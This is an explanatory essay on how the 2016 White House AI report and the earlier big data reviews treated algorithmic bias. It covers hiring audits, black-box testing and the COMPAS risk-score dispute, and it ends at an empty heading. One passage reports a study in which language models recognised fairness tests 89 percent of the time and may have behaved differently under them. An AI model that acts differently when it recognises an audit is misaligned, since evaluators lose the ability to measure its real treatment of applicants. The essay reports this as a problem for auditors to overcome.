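# Fairness, algorithmic bias and accountability in the 2016 White House AI reports

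## The reports and what the AI report took from the big data reviews

The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (the AI report) is a survey of AI policy with 23 recommendations. The Obama White House published it in October 2016. The council coordinates science and technology policy across the federal government. Most of the report deals with research funding, self-driving cars, drones, jobs, cybersecurity and weapons. A little over two pages, headed "Justice, Fairness, and Accountability", cover the use of AI in consequential decisions, meaning those that seriously affect a person, such as decisions about bail, jobs, credit or benefits. White House staff had already worked on that problem in two reviews of "big data", published in 2014 and 2016, and the section draws on both.

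### How the White House wrote the AI report

The council's Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence, formed only in May 2016, wrote the report. Ed Felten, a computer scientist who was then Deputy U.S. Chief Technology Officer, co-chaired the subcommittee with Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Twenty departments and agencies were represented, including the Department of Justice and the Central Intelligence Agency.

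To gather public input, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) held five workshops with universities and other partners between May 24 and July 7, in Seattle, Washington, D.C., Palo Alto, Pittsburgh and New York. More than 2,000 people attended. OSTP also issued a request for comment in June, which drew 161 responses. Justice and fairness came up at the workshops on law and governance, on social good, and on social and economic impacts. The subcommittee made no new measurements, and the fairness section of the AI report is largely an account of what speakers argued at those three workshops and of findings that journalists and outside researchers had already published.

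The AI report has two companion reports. The *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* came out alongside it and covers federally funded research. *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* followed in December 2016 and covers jobs and wages.

The subcommittee found no definition of AI that all practitioners accept, and for questions of fairness the more useful term is machine learning. The AI report describes a practitioner who starts with historical data and splits it into a training set and a test set. The practitioner then picks a model, which is a mathematical structure with adjustable parameters (sometimes many millions of them), and an objective function, which scores how desirable the results of each setting are. Training means adjusting the parameters to raise that score. The practitioner uses the test set to check how well the resulting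 rule does on cases not used in training. In the older "expert system" approach, programmers interviewed specialists and wrote their criteria into code, whereas nobody writes the rule in machine learning, so it may be used to sort people before anyone has read it.

The earlier reviews used the term "big data" for data too large, too varied or too fast-moving for traditional methods. Big data and AI overlap heavily. The subcommittee noted that AI researchers had developed many of the techniques later called big data algorithms.

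### The 2014 review

President Obama ordered the first review on January 17, 2014, in a speech about reforming signals intelligence, the government's interception of communications. He gave his counselor John Podesta 90 days to study how big data was changing government, business and private life. Podesta worked with the secretaries of commerce and energy, the president's science adviser, John Holdren, and economic adviser, Jeffrey Zients. OSTP helped organise conferences at three universities and gathered more than 70 responses to a request for information. The resulting report, the Executive Office of the President's *Big Data* (2014), appeared in May.

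Silva and Kenney (2018), in *Algorithms Platforms and Bias*, observed that the report by Podesta's group was meant to focus on privacy but also took up digital discrimination, which became more prominent in public debate afterwards. The report's discussion of discrimination begins with companies that collect and sell information about consumers. Under American law, a lender that turns someone down because of an ordinary credit report must tell them, and they can see the file and have errors corrected. By 2014 companies were also selling scores that fell outside those laws, on matters such as a person's ability to pay, job security or likely health. Podesta's group warned that such products "raise the potential of encoding discrimination in automated decisions".

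When prejudice is "encoded", unequal treatment becomes part of a formula that applies to everyone it scores and looks neutral. The group compared this with redlining, in which banks drew lines around neighbourhoods and refused to lend inside them. A neighbourhood could serve as a proxy for race, a variable that stands in for a trait because the two are correlated. The 2014 big data report gives a milder modern case from retail. Some shops used an algorithm that set discounts by the customer's estimated location, and people in higher-income areas got bigger discounts. The group acknowledged that weak competition in some neighbourhoods may have caused the difference. Lawyers call this kind of result disparate impact, in which a rule that is neutral on its face burdens one group more than another, regardless of intent.

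The 2014 big data report gives two further examples of how discrimination can arise without anyone planning it. One is Street Bump, a smartphone app that Boston developed to find rough road surfaces. It used the phone's motion sensor and location to detect bumps as people drove, and sent the readings to the city's public works department. Poor and elderly residents were less likely to own a smartphone or download the app, so if the city had simply released it to the public, it might have sent repair crews to wealthier streets. The developers foresaw this before the launch and avoided it by giving the app first to the city's road inspectors, who cover all neighbourhoods equally, and using the public's readings as a supplement. The app had recorded 36,992 bumps by the time of the report.

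E-Verify is a better case because evaluators had measured its errors. Employers use this federal system to check whether a new employee may legally work in the United States by comparing the employee's details with government records. Errors tend to be more common for people with several surnames and women who changed their name on marriage. A 2009 evaluation found that the system at first mistakenly failed to confirm 0.3 percent of citizens and 2.1 percent of non-citizens. Many of these workers were confirmed a few days later, but even a short delay puts a new employee in an awkward position.

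Podesta's group added that the government had since improved the system, with initial mismatches falling over five years by 60 percent for citizens and 30 percent for non-citizens. These figures are not pure error rates, because some mismatches correctly flag people who have no right to work. If 40 percent of the citizens' mismatches remained and 70 percent of the non-citizens', the ratio of the non-citizens' rate to the citizens' had grown by three quarters, though the gap in percentage points had probably narrowed. Whether the system had become fairer depends on which comparison matters more, a question the group did not raise.

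*The White House is Starting to Get it Right on Big Data* (New, 2016), a commentary for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, complained that the 2014 review rested almost entirely on hypothetical worries. This is right about Street Bump but too harsh about E-Verify and the shops' pricing. A fairer complaint might be that none of the three cases shows a machine learning system going wrong, since they involved a reporting app, a record-matching system and a pricing rule.

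Podesta's group proposed a remedy based mainly on enforcement. One of its six headline recommendations was that the government's leading civil rights and consumer protection agencies build up their technical expertise so that they could recognise when data analysis had discriminatory effects on legally protected groups. The agencies were also to draw up a plan for investigating and resolving violations. The recommendation named the Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against discrimination at work. Laws against discrimination in lending, housing and hiring already existed, but investigators would have trouble applying them to a scoring formula they could not examine. The group also wanted civil rights offices to use the same analytical tools to find discrimination.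 Less prominently, it suggested that law enforcement agencies examine how federal grants for surveillance technology could encourage responsible use, and the AI report later included a modified version of this idea.

Two follow-ups came in February 2015. One was an interim report on the big data work, which the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights welcomed in *In Interim Report, White House Emphasizes Civil Rights Implications of Big Data* (2015). The other was a study of differential pricing, the practice of charging customers different prices for the same product. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, noted in *White House Report on "Big Data" Explores Price Discrimination, Opaque Decisionmaking* (2015) that the White House had acknowledged the failure of self-regulation and called for more transparency and consumer control.

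### The 2016 civil rights report

In May 2016 the White House returned to discrimination in a dedicated report, *Big Data: A Report on Algorithmic Systems, Opportunity, and Civil Rights*. Cecilia Muñoz, director of the Domestic Policy Council, Megan Smith, the U.S. Chief Technology Officer, and DJ Patil, the government's chief data scientist, produced the 24-page report. Its opening part explains how bias gets into algorithmic systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *White House Releases Report on Big Data and Discrimination* summarised this part as covering problems with the inputs and problems with the algorithms themselves. The rest of the report presents four case studies, on credit, employment, higher education and criminal justice.

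Each case study sets out an existing problem, an opportunity for data to ease it, and the challenge of doing so without new harm, as the table of contents reprinted by Data Science Central shows. In credit, the problem is that many Americans have a thin credit file or none, and so cannot borrow affordably. The opportunity is for lenders to judge them on other data, and the challenge is to widen access while keeping the consumer rights that guard against discrimination. Nextgov's *White House* (2016) notes that newer credit scores might draw on sources as detailed as location data or social media activity, which raises the chance of error, and that consumers who are not used to dealing with large institutions probably will not know how to get a mistake fixed. In hiring, the kind of software that might screen people out could also help recruiters search for skilled candidates from underrepresented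 groups.

The civil rights report presented the matter more hopefully than its 2014 predecessor, and New liked it for that reason. He praised the White House for recognising that big data was not itself the cause of bias. But Podesta's group had already written in 2014 that data analysis could expose discrimination as well as produce it.

Muñoz, Smith and Patil wrote in a blog post, quoted by the federal management news site ExecutiveGov, that the purpose of their report was "not to offer remedies to the issues it raises" but to identify them and prompt conversation, research and action. In keeping with that aim, they asked agencies and companies to invest in research and technical leadership. They also called for standards for government and private use and, as Schneier on Security's *White House Report on Big Data Discrimination* (2016) relayed, for computer and data science programmes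 to promote fairness as part of professional ethics.

Two of the recommendations dealt in more detail with accountability for a system's results. One was to promote research and industry work on auditing algorithms and testing them externally, to check that people are treated fairly. The Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK quoted it four years later in *Examining the Black Box* (2020), a British report on how to assess algorithms. The other was to encourage companies to design systems that let people correct inaccurate data and appeal decisions based on an algorithm. This comes closest to what someone harmed by a bad score would want, but it only encouraged companies and gave no one a right to a correction or an appeal.

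Civil rights and privacy groups welcomed the report. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 200 organisations, responded in *Civil and Human Rights Coalition Applauds Big Data and Civil Rights Report* (2016). Its leader, Wade Henderson, called the report an important acknowledgment of the need for care and urged federal agencies "to do even more". The coalition had a stake in the subject because it and 13 other groups had issued civil rights principles for big data in 2014, which Podesta's group had cited in its passage on redlining. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Report Points to Risks with Big Data* (2016) connected the new report to the 2014 warning about encoded discrimination and to the center's own campaign for algorithmic transparency.

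The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, a well-known critic of opaque scoring systems, called it "a remarkable report" in *White House report on big data and civil rights* (2016), a post on her blog mathbabe. She was especially pleased that the report's summary mentioned using big data techniques to detect bias. The report also pleased New, who had thought the 2014 warnings almost entirely hypothetical. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips was less satisfied. Its *Big Data, Background Checks, and Discrimination* (2016) called the report too vague for anyone to infer a new enforcement policy, or even which institution would have to fix the problems. That was a fair point for an employer wondering whether its screening software was lawful. Henderson's call for agencies to do more suggests that the report's admirers saw some of the same gap.

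### What the AI report kept, added and left out

The AI report came out five months later. In the letter introducing it, Holdren and Smith wrote that it built on the earlier big data work. Holdren had also signed the letter introducing the 2014 big data report, and Smith had helped produce the civil rights report. The AI report keeps the central idea that discrimination needs no intent and the warning that incomplete or biased data can make existing bias worse. Its main settings are still criminal justice and hiring, and it continues the interest in testing.

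The largest addition concerns why these systems are hard to understand. In 2014 the obstacle was secrecy. Companies knew what went into their scores but did not tell, a problem that a disclosure rule would solve, at least in principle. The subcommittee described an obstacle that disclosure alone does not remove. A trained model's procedure is available in full mathematical detail, but there may be too much of it for anyone to interpret, including the people who built it. The explanation of who is to blame for bias also changed. In a box explaining algorithms, the 2014 big data report traces their steps to the author's "knowledge, motives, biases, and desired outcomes". The subcommittee treated it as a misconception that bias gets in only when developers are themselves biased.

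The AI report's other addition is attention to the government's own use of AI. The earlier reviews had covered E-Verify, a federal system, but the 2014 section on discrimination called mainly on enforcement agencies to act. Under Recommendations 16 and 17 of the AI report, federal agencies should take care over the fairness of the systems they use for consequential decisions and of those they pay for through grants to states and cities.

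Much of the earlier material dropped out. Data brokers, unregulated consumer scores and differential pricing have no place in the fairness section, and neither do the case studies on credit and higher education. The recommendations changed even more. Of the 23, only Recommendations 16 and 17 mention fairness at all. The rest cover:

- public benefit and open data (1 and 2)
- agencies' capacity to use and regulate AI (3 to 6)
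- transport (7 to 9)
- monitoring progress in AI (10 to 12)
- research, the workforce and the economy (13 to 15)
- ethics teaching and safety engineering (18 and 19)
- international engagement, cybersecurity and weapons (20 to 23)

None of the 23 recommendations is directed at the civil rights and consumer agencies that Podesta's group had named. Recommendation 5 comes closest, since it would have agencies bring in senior technical experts when they set regulatory policy, but it applies to "AI-enabled products", and the examples around it are cars and aircraft. None of the recommendations gives a person the right to learn that a system was involved in a decision, to correct the data behind it or to appeal the outcome. Even the civil rights report's mild encouragement of correction and appeal is missing.

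The subcommittee may have seen no need to repeat what the earlier reports had said about enforcement. It also reported that those who answered the request for comment generally thought existing regulation had the right goals and structure, and that broad new rules for AI would be unwise. Its membership may have mattered too, since the Department of Justice had a seat but the AI report's list of members does not include the Federal Trade Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau or the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Among the harms the subcommittee described was a hiring model that learns from biased past decisions and repeats them, but it did not ask the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which would receive a rejected applicant's complaint, to do anything.

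## How the reports explain bias and how they propose to find it

The 2016 civil rights report divided the causes of bias into faulty data and faulty design. Megan Smith, one of its authors, more loosely blamed "imperfect inputs, logic, probability, and people" in a blog post quoted in GovInsider's *US report warns on big data discrimination*. The subcommittee behind the AI report recognised both kinds of fault but was more interested in why competent developers miss bias and what kinds of test might detect it.

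### Faulty data and faulty design

The Future of Privacy Forum's summary of the civil rights report noted that data may be incomplete, out of date or unrepresentative. Nextgov added that even a well-built algorithm will falter if its data is poorly chosen or wrongly recorded. Street Bump's data would have been unrepresentative if Boston had relied only on the public's phones.

Design faults are harder to spot because every entry in the data may be correct. In one of the civil rights report's hiring examples, an employer wants people who will stay with the company, and a system finds that employees who live near work generally stay longer. It then marks down applicants who live farther away. If the people living near the office are mostly white or well-off, the shortlist will be too, although nobody entered race or income. The link between a short commute and long service may be real. The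 bias comes from the developer's decisions to select for length of service and to let the system use addresses, so that a pattern among past employees counts against new applicants who live farther away.

Lending has a similar problem. A lender may score someone without a credit history based on their social connections, but that person's friends may also have had little to do with banks, so the score can widen the gap in access to credit that the new data was supposed to close. The Federal Trade Commission had similarly concluded that a company that targets ads for financial products at consumers with certain characteristics may never show those ads to low-income people who would qualify.

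The employment law firm Fisher Phillips criticized another hiring example from the civil rights report. A system that requires a minimum exposure to computers may exclude women, who on average start using them later than men, and some applicants because of their age. The firm objected that this was "to examine correlation without analyzing causation". It has a point if the job requires someone comfortable with computers, but length of exposure is only a rough measure of skill, which an employer could test directly.

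### Learning from past hires

The AI report gives the example of a hiring model that learns from an employer's earlier decisions. If the company's managers regularly turned down qualified women, the records list those women as poor candidates, and the model will turn down women like them. The National Science and Technology Council's subcommittee added that a system designed to find people who resemble past hires may keep choosing people like those already on the team. This can happen even if the managers judged every applicant fairly, for instance because few women applied in earlier years.

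Testing the model in the usual way would not reveal the problem, because the test set comes from the same records. A model that repeats the managers' prejudice will match the decisions in those records and score as accurate.

Deleting sex and race from the records does little good either. In *How big data is unfair* (2014), an essay the subcommittee drew on, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt pointed out that rich data usually contains such traits several times over, so an algorithm can infer them from what remains. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) describes a test of this on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The researchers took anonymised résumés that were equally good for a job and added details, such as hobbies and activities, that hint at a person's background. A fair model would pick each of two such résumés half the time, but the models favoured some groups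 over others. Some activities may be relevant to the job, as a robotics club might be to a technical one, but this probably does not explain all of the difference, because the groups came out in a similar order in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations.

### Biased results without biased developers

The subcommittee rejected the idea that only biased developers build biased systems. It accepted that a developer who wants a biased system can build one, and that unconscious bias may lead practitioners to put too little effort into preventing bias. But developers with the best intentions can also produce biased results, because they may not understand their own system well enough to foresee what it will do. A biased result is therefore poor evidence that the developers were prejudiced.

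The subcommittee's argument leaves room to blame a company that releases a screening tool without checking how it treats minorities, though for carelessness rather than for its attitudes. A sceptic may still see the argument as an excuse, because releasing the tool unchecked is a choice, whatever the company's staff think of minorities.

The subcommittee took its example from Hardt. Some online services require real names and use a model to find accounts with false ones. The model may learn that a first name is more likely to be false if nobody else in the data has it, because people who invent names tend to choose fanciful ones. This rule works for the population as a whole, but a small ethnic group with its own first names has fewer members to share them. More of its real names will therefore be unique, and the service will wrongly reject more of its members.

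A hypothetical example, not taken from the AI report, shows how large the effect can be. Among 10,000 people with genuine names, 9,800 belong to the majority and 200 to the minority. Each group has 200 first names of its own, and each person's name is a random draw from their group's list. A minority member's name is unique if none of the other 199 minority members has it. Each of them has a different name with probability 199/200, or 0.995, so the chance that the name is unique is 0.995 to the power 199, about 37 percent. For a majority member's name to be unique, none of the other 9,799 majority members can have it, and the chance of that is practically zero.

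The rule therefore flags about 74 of the 200 minority members and nobody in the majority. If the data also includes 500 false names, 400 of them unique, then about 84 percent of the names the rule flags are false, and it classifies more than 98 percent of all 10,500 names correctly. A developer who looked only at those two figures would think the rule works well.

In the subcommittee's version of Hardt's example, only the size of the group matters, so more data could fix the problem. With ten times as many people in the example above, the minority would have 2,000 members, and the chance of a unique name would fall from 37 percent to less than 0.01 percent. Hardt also blamed differences in custom, since names in some ethnic groups are far more diverse and few people share one. If parents in the group often coin new names, more data will not help much, and someone who knows the custom would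 have to change the rule.

Hardt's second point, which the subcommittee put in a footnote, is that a model may be less accurate for a smaller group. Models generally improve with more examples, and any representative data set has fewer examples of a minority. But if the same patterns hold in both groups, the majority's examples improve accuracy for the minority too. Hardt compared a model that is accurate only for the majority to a college that reviews the majority's applications carefully and tosses a coin for the rest.

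An average error rate can hide this. Hardt noted that if ethnic names make up a tenth of the total, a model with a 5 percent error rate might be wrong about half of them and right about all the others. He saw no easy fix. Training a separate model for each group means sorting people by ethnicity, which many would find objectionable in itself, and the groups overlap. Collecting more examples from the minority would help where possible, though he did not discuss it.

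### Listing what could go wrong

Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told the White House workshop on safety that, because AI algorithms were opaque, extensive testing was the most effective way to reduce the risk of unintended outcomes. Developers would write a long list of the bad outcomes that could occur and build specialised tests to rule them out.

The subcommittee illustrated the need for this with a photo-captioning model that labelled some close-up pictures of dark-skinned people's faces "gorilla". The developers had tested the model and found it accurate on a high percentage of photos. But these errors were rare, and average accuracy gives a racist insult the same weight as mistaking a lorry for a bus. The model had no concept of race or of the history that makes the caption so offensive. The subcommittee suggested that a better test would have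 concentrated on how the model labelled human faces, with people who could recognise an unacceptable caption checking some of the results.

The same reasoning explains why the subcommittee described fairness and safety as related "at a technical level". Whether a system screens job applicants or steers a car, its developers want to avoid unintended behaviour and need evidence that gives others good reason to trust it. Both kinds of system also face conditions outside the laboratory that nobody fully anticipated. One of the AI report's safety examples is a robot that learned to clean factory floors and might be dangerous in an office. A hiring model that learned from one company's staff could similarly go wrong at another company. The comparison is limited because fairness is harder to define than a plane crash. People disagree about what makes a score fair, and measures of fairness can conflict.

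The subcommittee described two ways to run such tests. Testing "in the wild" means presenting a system with situations and observing how it behaves. In black-box testing, the tester makes up inputs and observes the outputs without seeing how the system works inside. With made-up inputs, the tester can try situations that might not occur naturally, run more trials, and change one detail about a person while keeping the rest the same.

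### Black-box testing step by step

The subcommittee's reference for black-box testing was *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, by Datta, Sen and Zick (2016) of Carnegie Mellon, which set out to measure how much each input affects a system's decisions. Its example is a hypothetical moving company whose hiring software receives each applicant's age, gender, marital status, education and ability to lift heavy weights. Men can on average lift more, so gender and lifting ability both correlate with being hired, and one cannot tell from the hiring figures alone which of the two the software uses. The difference matters legally because an employer might defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity.

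The test runs as follows.

1. The tester chooses a quantity to watch, here the share of women that the software approves, which is 20 percent.
2. The tester replaces the gender entry in every woman's record with a random value and leaves her other entries alone.
3. The tester runs the altered records through the software. It approves as many women as before, so gender had no influence on the result.
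4. The tester restores the gender entries and does the same with lifting ability. Women's hiring goes up by 20 percent, so the software was relying on lifting ability.

In general, if Q is the quantity the tester is watching,

influence of an input = Q on the real records − Q with that input redrawn at random.

The random draw breaks the connection between gender and lifting ability, which is why the test can separate them.

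The tester can also measure a gap between groups, such as the difference in approval rates between women and everyone else. If randomising an input shrinks the gap, that input is a proxy helping to produce it. Many other variables may correlate with gender without doing harm. In the commuting example, a tester could randomise the applicants' distances from the office and see whether the gap between racial groups shrinks.

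Changing one input at a time often fails to show which inputs matter. Suppose a system approves only people who are both old and well paid. A young applicant on a low income stays rejected if the tester changes only the age or only the income, even though both matter. Datta and colleagues found the same problem in real data, using a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. For more than half of the 19,537 people they examined, changing any single input alone had no effect on that person's result.

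Their solution was to redraw several inputs together and average how much each one adds over every order in which they could be added. This average is the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. If a quarter of the people in the data are both old and well paid, redrawing age and income together changes the young applicant's result a quarter of the time, and each input is credited with half of that effect, or one eighth. An exact calculation is generally impractical with many inputs, but random sampling gives a good approximation.

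A tester using this method does not need to know how the system works, but does need more access than most outsiders have. The tester must be able to submit any input, see every output, and use the data on which the system operates.

### What tests of hiring systems have found

Researchers have since used made-up applicants to test the language models that employers might use for screening. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen models pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs in the United States. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in their names, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. Each model processed 24,024 pairs and had to answer yes or no on whether to offer each applicant a phone interview.

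The only model from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, approved White names 2.12 percentage points more often. An earlier field experiment, which sent fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, had found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

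The 2023 result fits the reports' account of systems that learn bias from records of human behaviour. The later results better fit the subcommittee's point about well-meaning developers. Gao and colleagues suggested that companies' efforts to correct their models after the initial training had pushed some of them past neutral and into a new bias, though they did not test this explanation.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied real applicants and comes closer to the warning about past hires. It analysed about 4.2 million applications that the company pymetrics screened between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games, and for each client pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The screening design is almost exactly the one the subcommittee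 had worried about, although the study was not a controlled experiment and the technology is older than today's language models.

Under American guidelines, a hiring method may attract scrutiny if it selects one group at less than four-fifths the rate of the most selected group and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, the system recommended 52.5 percent of applications from Black applicants and 58.3 percent of those from White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the test. When the researchers looked at each position separately, 10.62 percent of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions drew more than a quarter of the applications from Black applicants. Only about 40 percent of applicants had stated their race, so the true extent is uncertain.

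The games do not overtly involve race, and pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each model, so the disparities support the claim that bias can persist despite good intentions. They are weaker evidence about its cause, because Bommasani and colleagues measured the disparities without tracing them to the current employees who served as examples.

The case also shows the weakness of Moore's list, since a test finds only what someone thought to look for. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier checked the results for all positions together and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny. Checking any single model would also miss a pattern that Bommasani and colleagues found by following people across applications. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were recommended for none of them, more than chance would produce if the decisions were independent.

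In its discussion of the AI workforce, the subcommittee argued that developers with more varied backgrounds would help to avoid bias. Women made up 13.7 percent of participants at one of the largest AI research conferences in 2015. A more varied team might well have thought to test the captioning model on dark-skinned faces, though the subcommittee conceded that research on how diversity affects AI design was still limited.

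Language models add another difficulty because they can often recognise a test. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five current models 40,726 requests covering hiring, lending and emergency medicine. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap for Black names was probably no more than half a percentage point either way. That is smaller than most of the significant gaps Gao and colleagues reported, but the two studies had only one model in common.

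In one part of the experiment, the models had to rank four copies of the same application under names that suggested different races, and they ranked the copies equal every time. When the researchers asked an open question about the purpose of such requests, the models described them as tests of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. The models also ranked copies equal when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties do not prove that they were concealing a preference. But a tester who used only identical copies would learn nothing about how the models treat applicants who really differ.

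Vohra and Ravikiran therefore hid the comparison among applications of varying quality. Only 2 percent of the models' responses then identified the task as a fairness test unprompted, and the researchers still detected no racial gap. The applicant listed first did gain about a tenth of a place in the ranking, an effect at least comparable in size to any demographic difference they measured. Rewording the instructions seemed to make the models rank applicants with Black names lower, until the researchers noticed that they had put the Black and White names on different applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the effect almost disappeared.

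## Risk scores and predictive policing

In the AI report's chapter on AI for the public good, the National Science and Technology Council's subcommittee wrote that AI could improve crime reporting, policing, bail, sentencing and parole. But it later warned that crime data is often missing or poor, and that AI can make bias worse if it learns from such data. It added that some judges and prison officials were already using "apparently biased" tools to predict who would reoffend.

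### Hopes and early warnings

The subcommittee named no system that had improved any of these decisions. It said only that the administration was exploring how AI might help two existing programmes. The Police Data Initiative began in 2015 with 21 jurisdictions. The White House's *Launching the Police Data Initiative* describes its purpose as helping police departments use data and technology to build trust. The Data-Driven Justice Initiative followed in June 2016 and grew to 120 jurisdictions, according to the Department of Justice. It dealt with people whose mental illness, addiction or poverty brings them into frequent contact with the police. Neither programme's purpose requires software that forecasts who will commit a crime.

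Two years earlier, in its first big data report, the White House (2014) noted that police in Los Angeles and Memphis used forecasting software to find crime "hotspots", and that many cities credited extra patrols there with meaningful falls in property crime. Philadelphia had software that used about two dozen variables, including age, criminal history and location, to predict which parolees would commit another crime and so needed closer supervision.

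Podesta's group called forecasting individuals' behaviour controversial. Its main example was Chicago, where police had used an algorithm to list roughly 400 people thought likely to be involved in violent crime. The algorithm relied heavily on whom a person associated with. For surveillance and searches, the Constitution requires "individualized suspicion", a reason to suspect a particular person, and the group wanted a careful review of what counts as such a reason.

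The criminal justice case study in the 2016 civil rights report was more hopeful, presenting data as a way to make policing more transparent and effective, with a warning about unequal treatment. Cathy O'Neil wrote on mathbabe that the report's case studies were well chosen but included too few examples of harm that was already happening. The non-profit news organisation ProPublica published an example of such harm less than three weeks after the report came out.

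### ProPublica's study of COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial risk assessment tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again or miss court. Defendants answer a questionnaire when they enter jail, and the software turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10. Its maker, Northpointe, labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters used Florida's open-records law to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 scored before trial, then matched names and birth dates with court records to see who had a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. A check of 400 cases suggested that just under 4 percent of the matches were wrong.

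For the main comparison, ProPublica had two years of records on 7,214 people. It counted medium and high scores together as a flag, because Northpointe's own guide said that supervising agencies took more interest in both. These are the results for the two largest groups:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share with a new arrest (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
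| Share flagged among those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Share not flagged among those with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Share with a new arrest among those flagged (predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased because black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been flagged as higher risk. When it counted only high scores, they were three times as likely.

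Northpointe replied that its scores had similar predictive value for both groups, so a flag meant about the same thing for each. ProPublica's own figures, 63 and 59 percent, support this. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova found that black and white defendants with the same score, on a scale of 1 to 10, had roughly the same rate of new arrests. The two sides largely agreed on the numbers but disagreed about which ones measured fairness.

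Some of ProPublica's other evidence is weaker. The reporters calculated that black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of similar age, sex and criminal history who had the same outcome. But age was the strongest predictor of the score, and they sorted people into only three age bands. If black defendants within a band tended to be younger, some of the effect of age would look like an effect of race.

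Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, also found an important problem in how ProPublica built its two-year samples. If a sample contains too many or too few people with new arrests, its base rates and predictive values will be wrong. The false positive rate is less affected because it is calculated only from people without a new arrest.

COMPAS was not very accurate for anyone. ProPublica's counts imply that it classified 65 percent of defendants correctly, while calling everyone low risk would have been correct for 55 percent.

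### Why the two measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that Northpointe's kind of fairness makes ProPublica's kind impossible when the groups have different base rates. Her formula follows from the definitions alone, so it holds for any tool that sorts people into high and low risk:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

As in the table, FPR is the false positive rate, p is the base rate, PPV is the positive predictive value and FNR is the false negative rate.

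Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 defendants. In the first group the base rate is 50 percent, so 500 people will have a new arrest. The tool misses 40 percent of them and flags the other 300. Those 300 are 60 percent of all flags, so the tool also flags 200 of the 500 people who will have no new arrest, a false positive rate of 40 percent.

In the second group, the base rate is 40 percent. The tool flags 240 of the 400 people who will have a new arrest and 160 of the 600 who will not, so the false positive rate is 27 percent. In both groups, 60 percent of the flags are correct, but a person who will not have a new arrest is about 50 percent more likely to be flagged in the first group than in the second.

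The Broward figures follow the same pattern. Under the formula, if white defendants had the same base rate as black defendants but kept their own PPV and FNR, their false positive rate would be 38 percent instead of 23. The rest of the gap comes from the tool's lower FNR for black defendants, partly offset by their slightly higher PPV.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result for scores that state a probability. They considered three conditions:

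- Calibration: of the people in either group who get a score of, say, 30 percent, about 30 percent have a new arrest.
- Balance among people without a new arrest: their average score is the same in both groups.
- Balance among people with a new arrest: their average score is the same in both groups.

All three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal or the tool predicts perfectly. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its members who will have a new arrest, and y the average score of those who will not. If the scores are calibrated, the group's average score equals its base rate, so px + (1 − p)y = p. This rearranges to (1 − p)y = p(1 − x). If x and y are the same for both groups, only one value of p can satisfy the equation, so the base rates must be equal. The exception is x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that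 nearly meeting the three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

A developer could equalize the false positive rates by setting a higher bar for flagging black defendants. But then a flag would mean a higher risk for a black defendant than for a white one, and a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat the two differently. If the rates are left uneven and flagged defendants receive a harsher penalty, black defendants who would not reoffend are punished more on average than white defendants who would not. Chouldechova showed that this gap equals the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag meant 100 more days in jail, the gap in Broward County would be about three weeks.

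She thought it could be right to balance error rates when a flag leads to punishment, even if that meant giving up equal predictive value. When a flag leads to help, such as drug treatment, a false positive does less harm and the case for balancing is weaker.

The subcommittee did not discuss any of this. The omission is understandable, since Kleinberg and colleagues released their proof only a few weeks before the AI report and Chouldechova's paper appeared in the same month. But it leaves "apparently biased" without a clear meaning. COMPAS was biased when judged by its false positive rates and close to even when judged by its predictive values. A federal agency trying to avoid buying a biased tool would not have learned from the AI report which figure to check.

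Both measures also count new arrests as reoffending, so neither can detect bias in those arrests. If police are quicker to arrest black people for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates reflects policing, and a score that predicts arrests equally well for both groups will overstate how often black defendants offend. ProPublica quoted Canadian researchers who had studied another risk score and suspected that bias in the justice system might distort measures of "true" reoffending.

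### The case for risk scores

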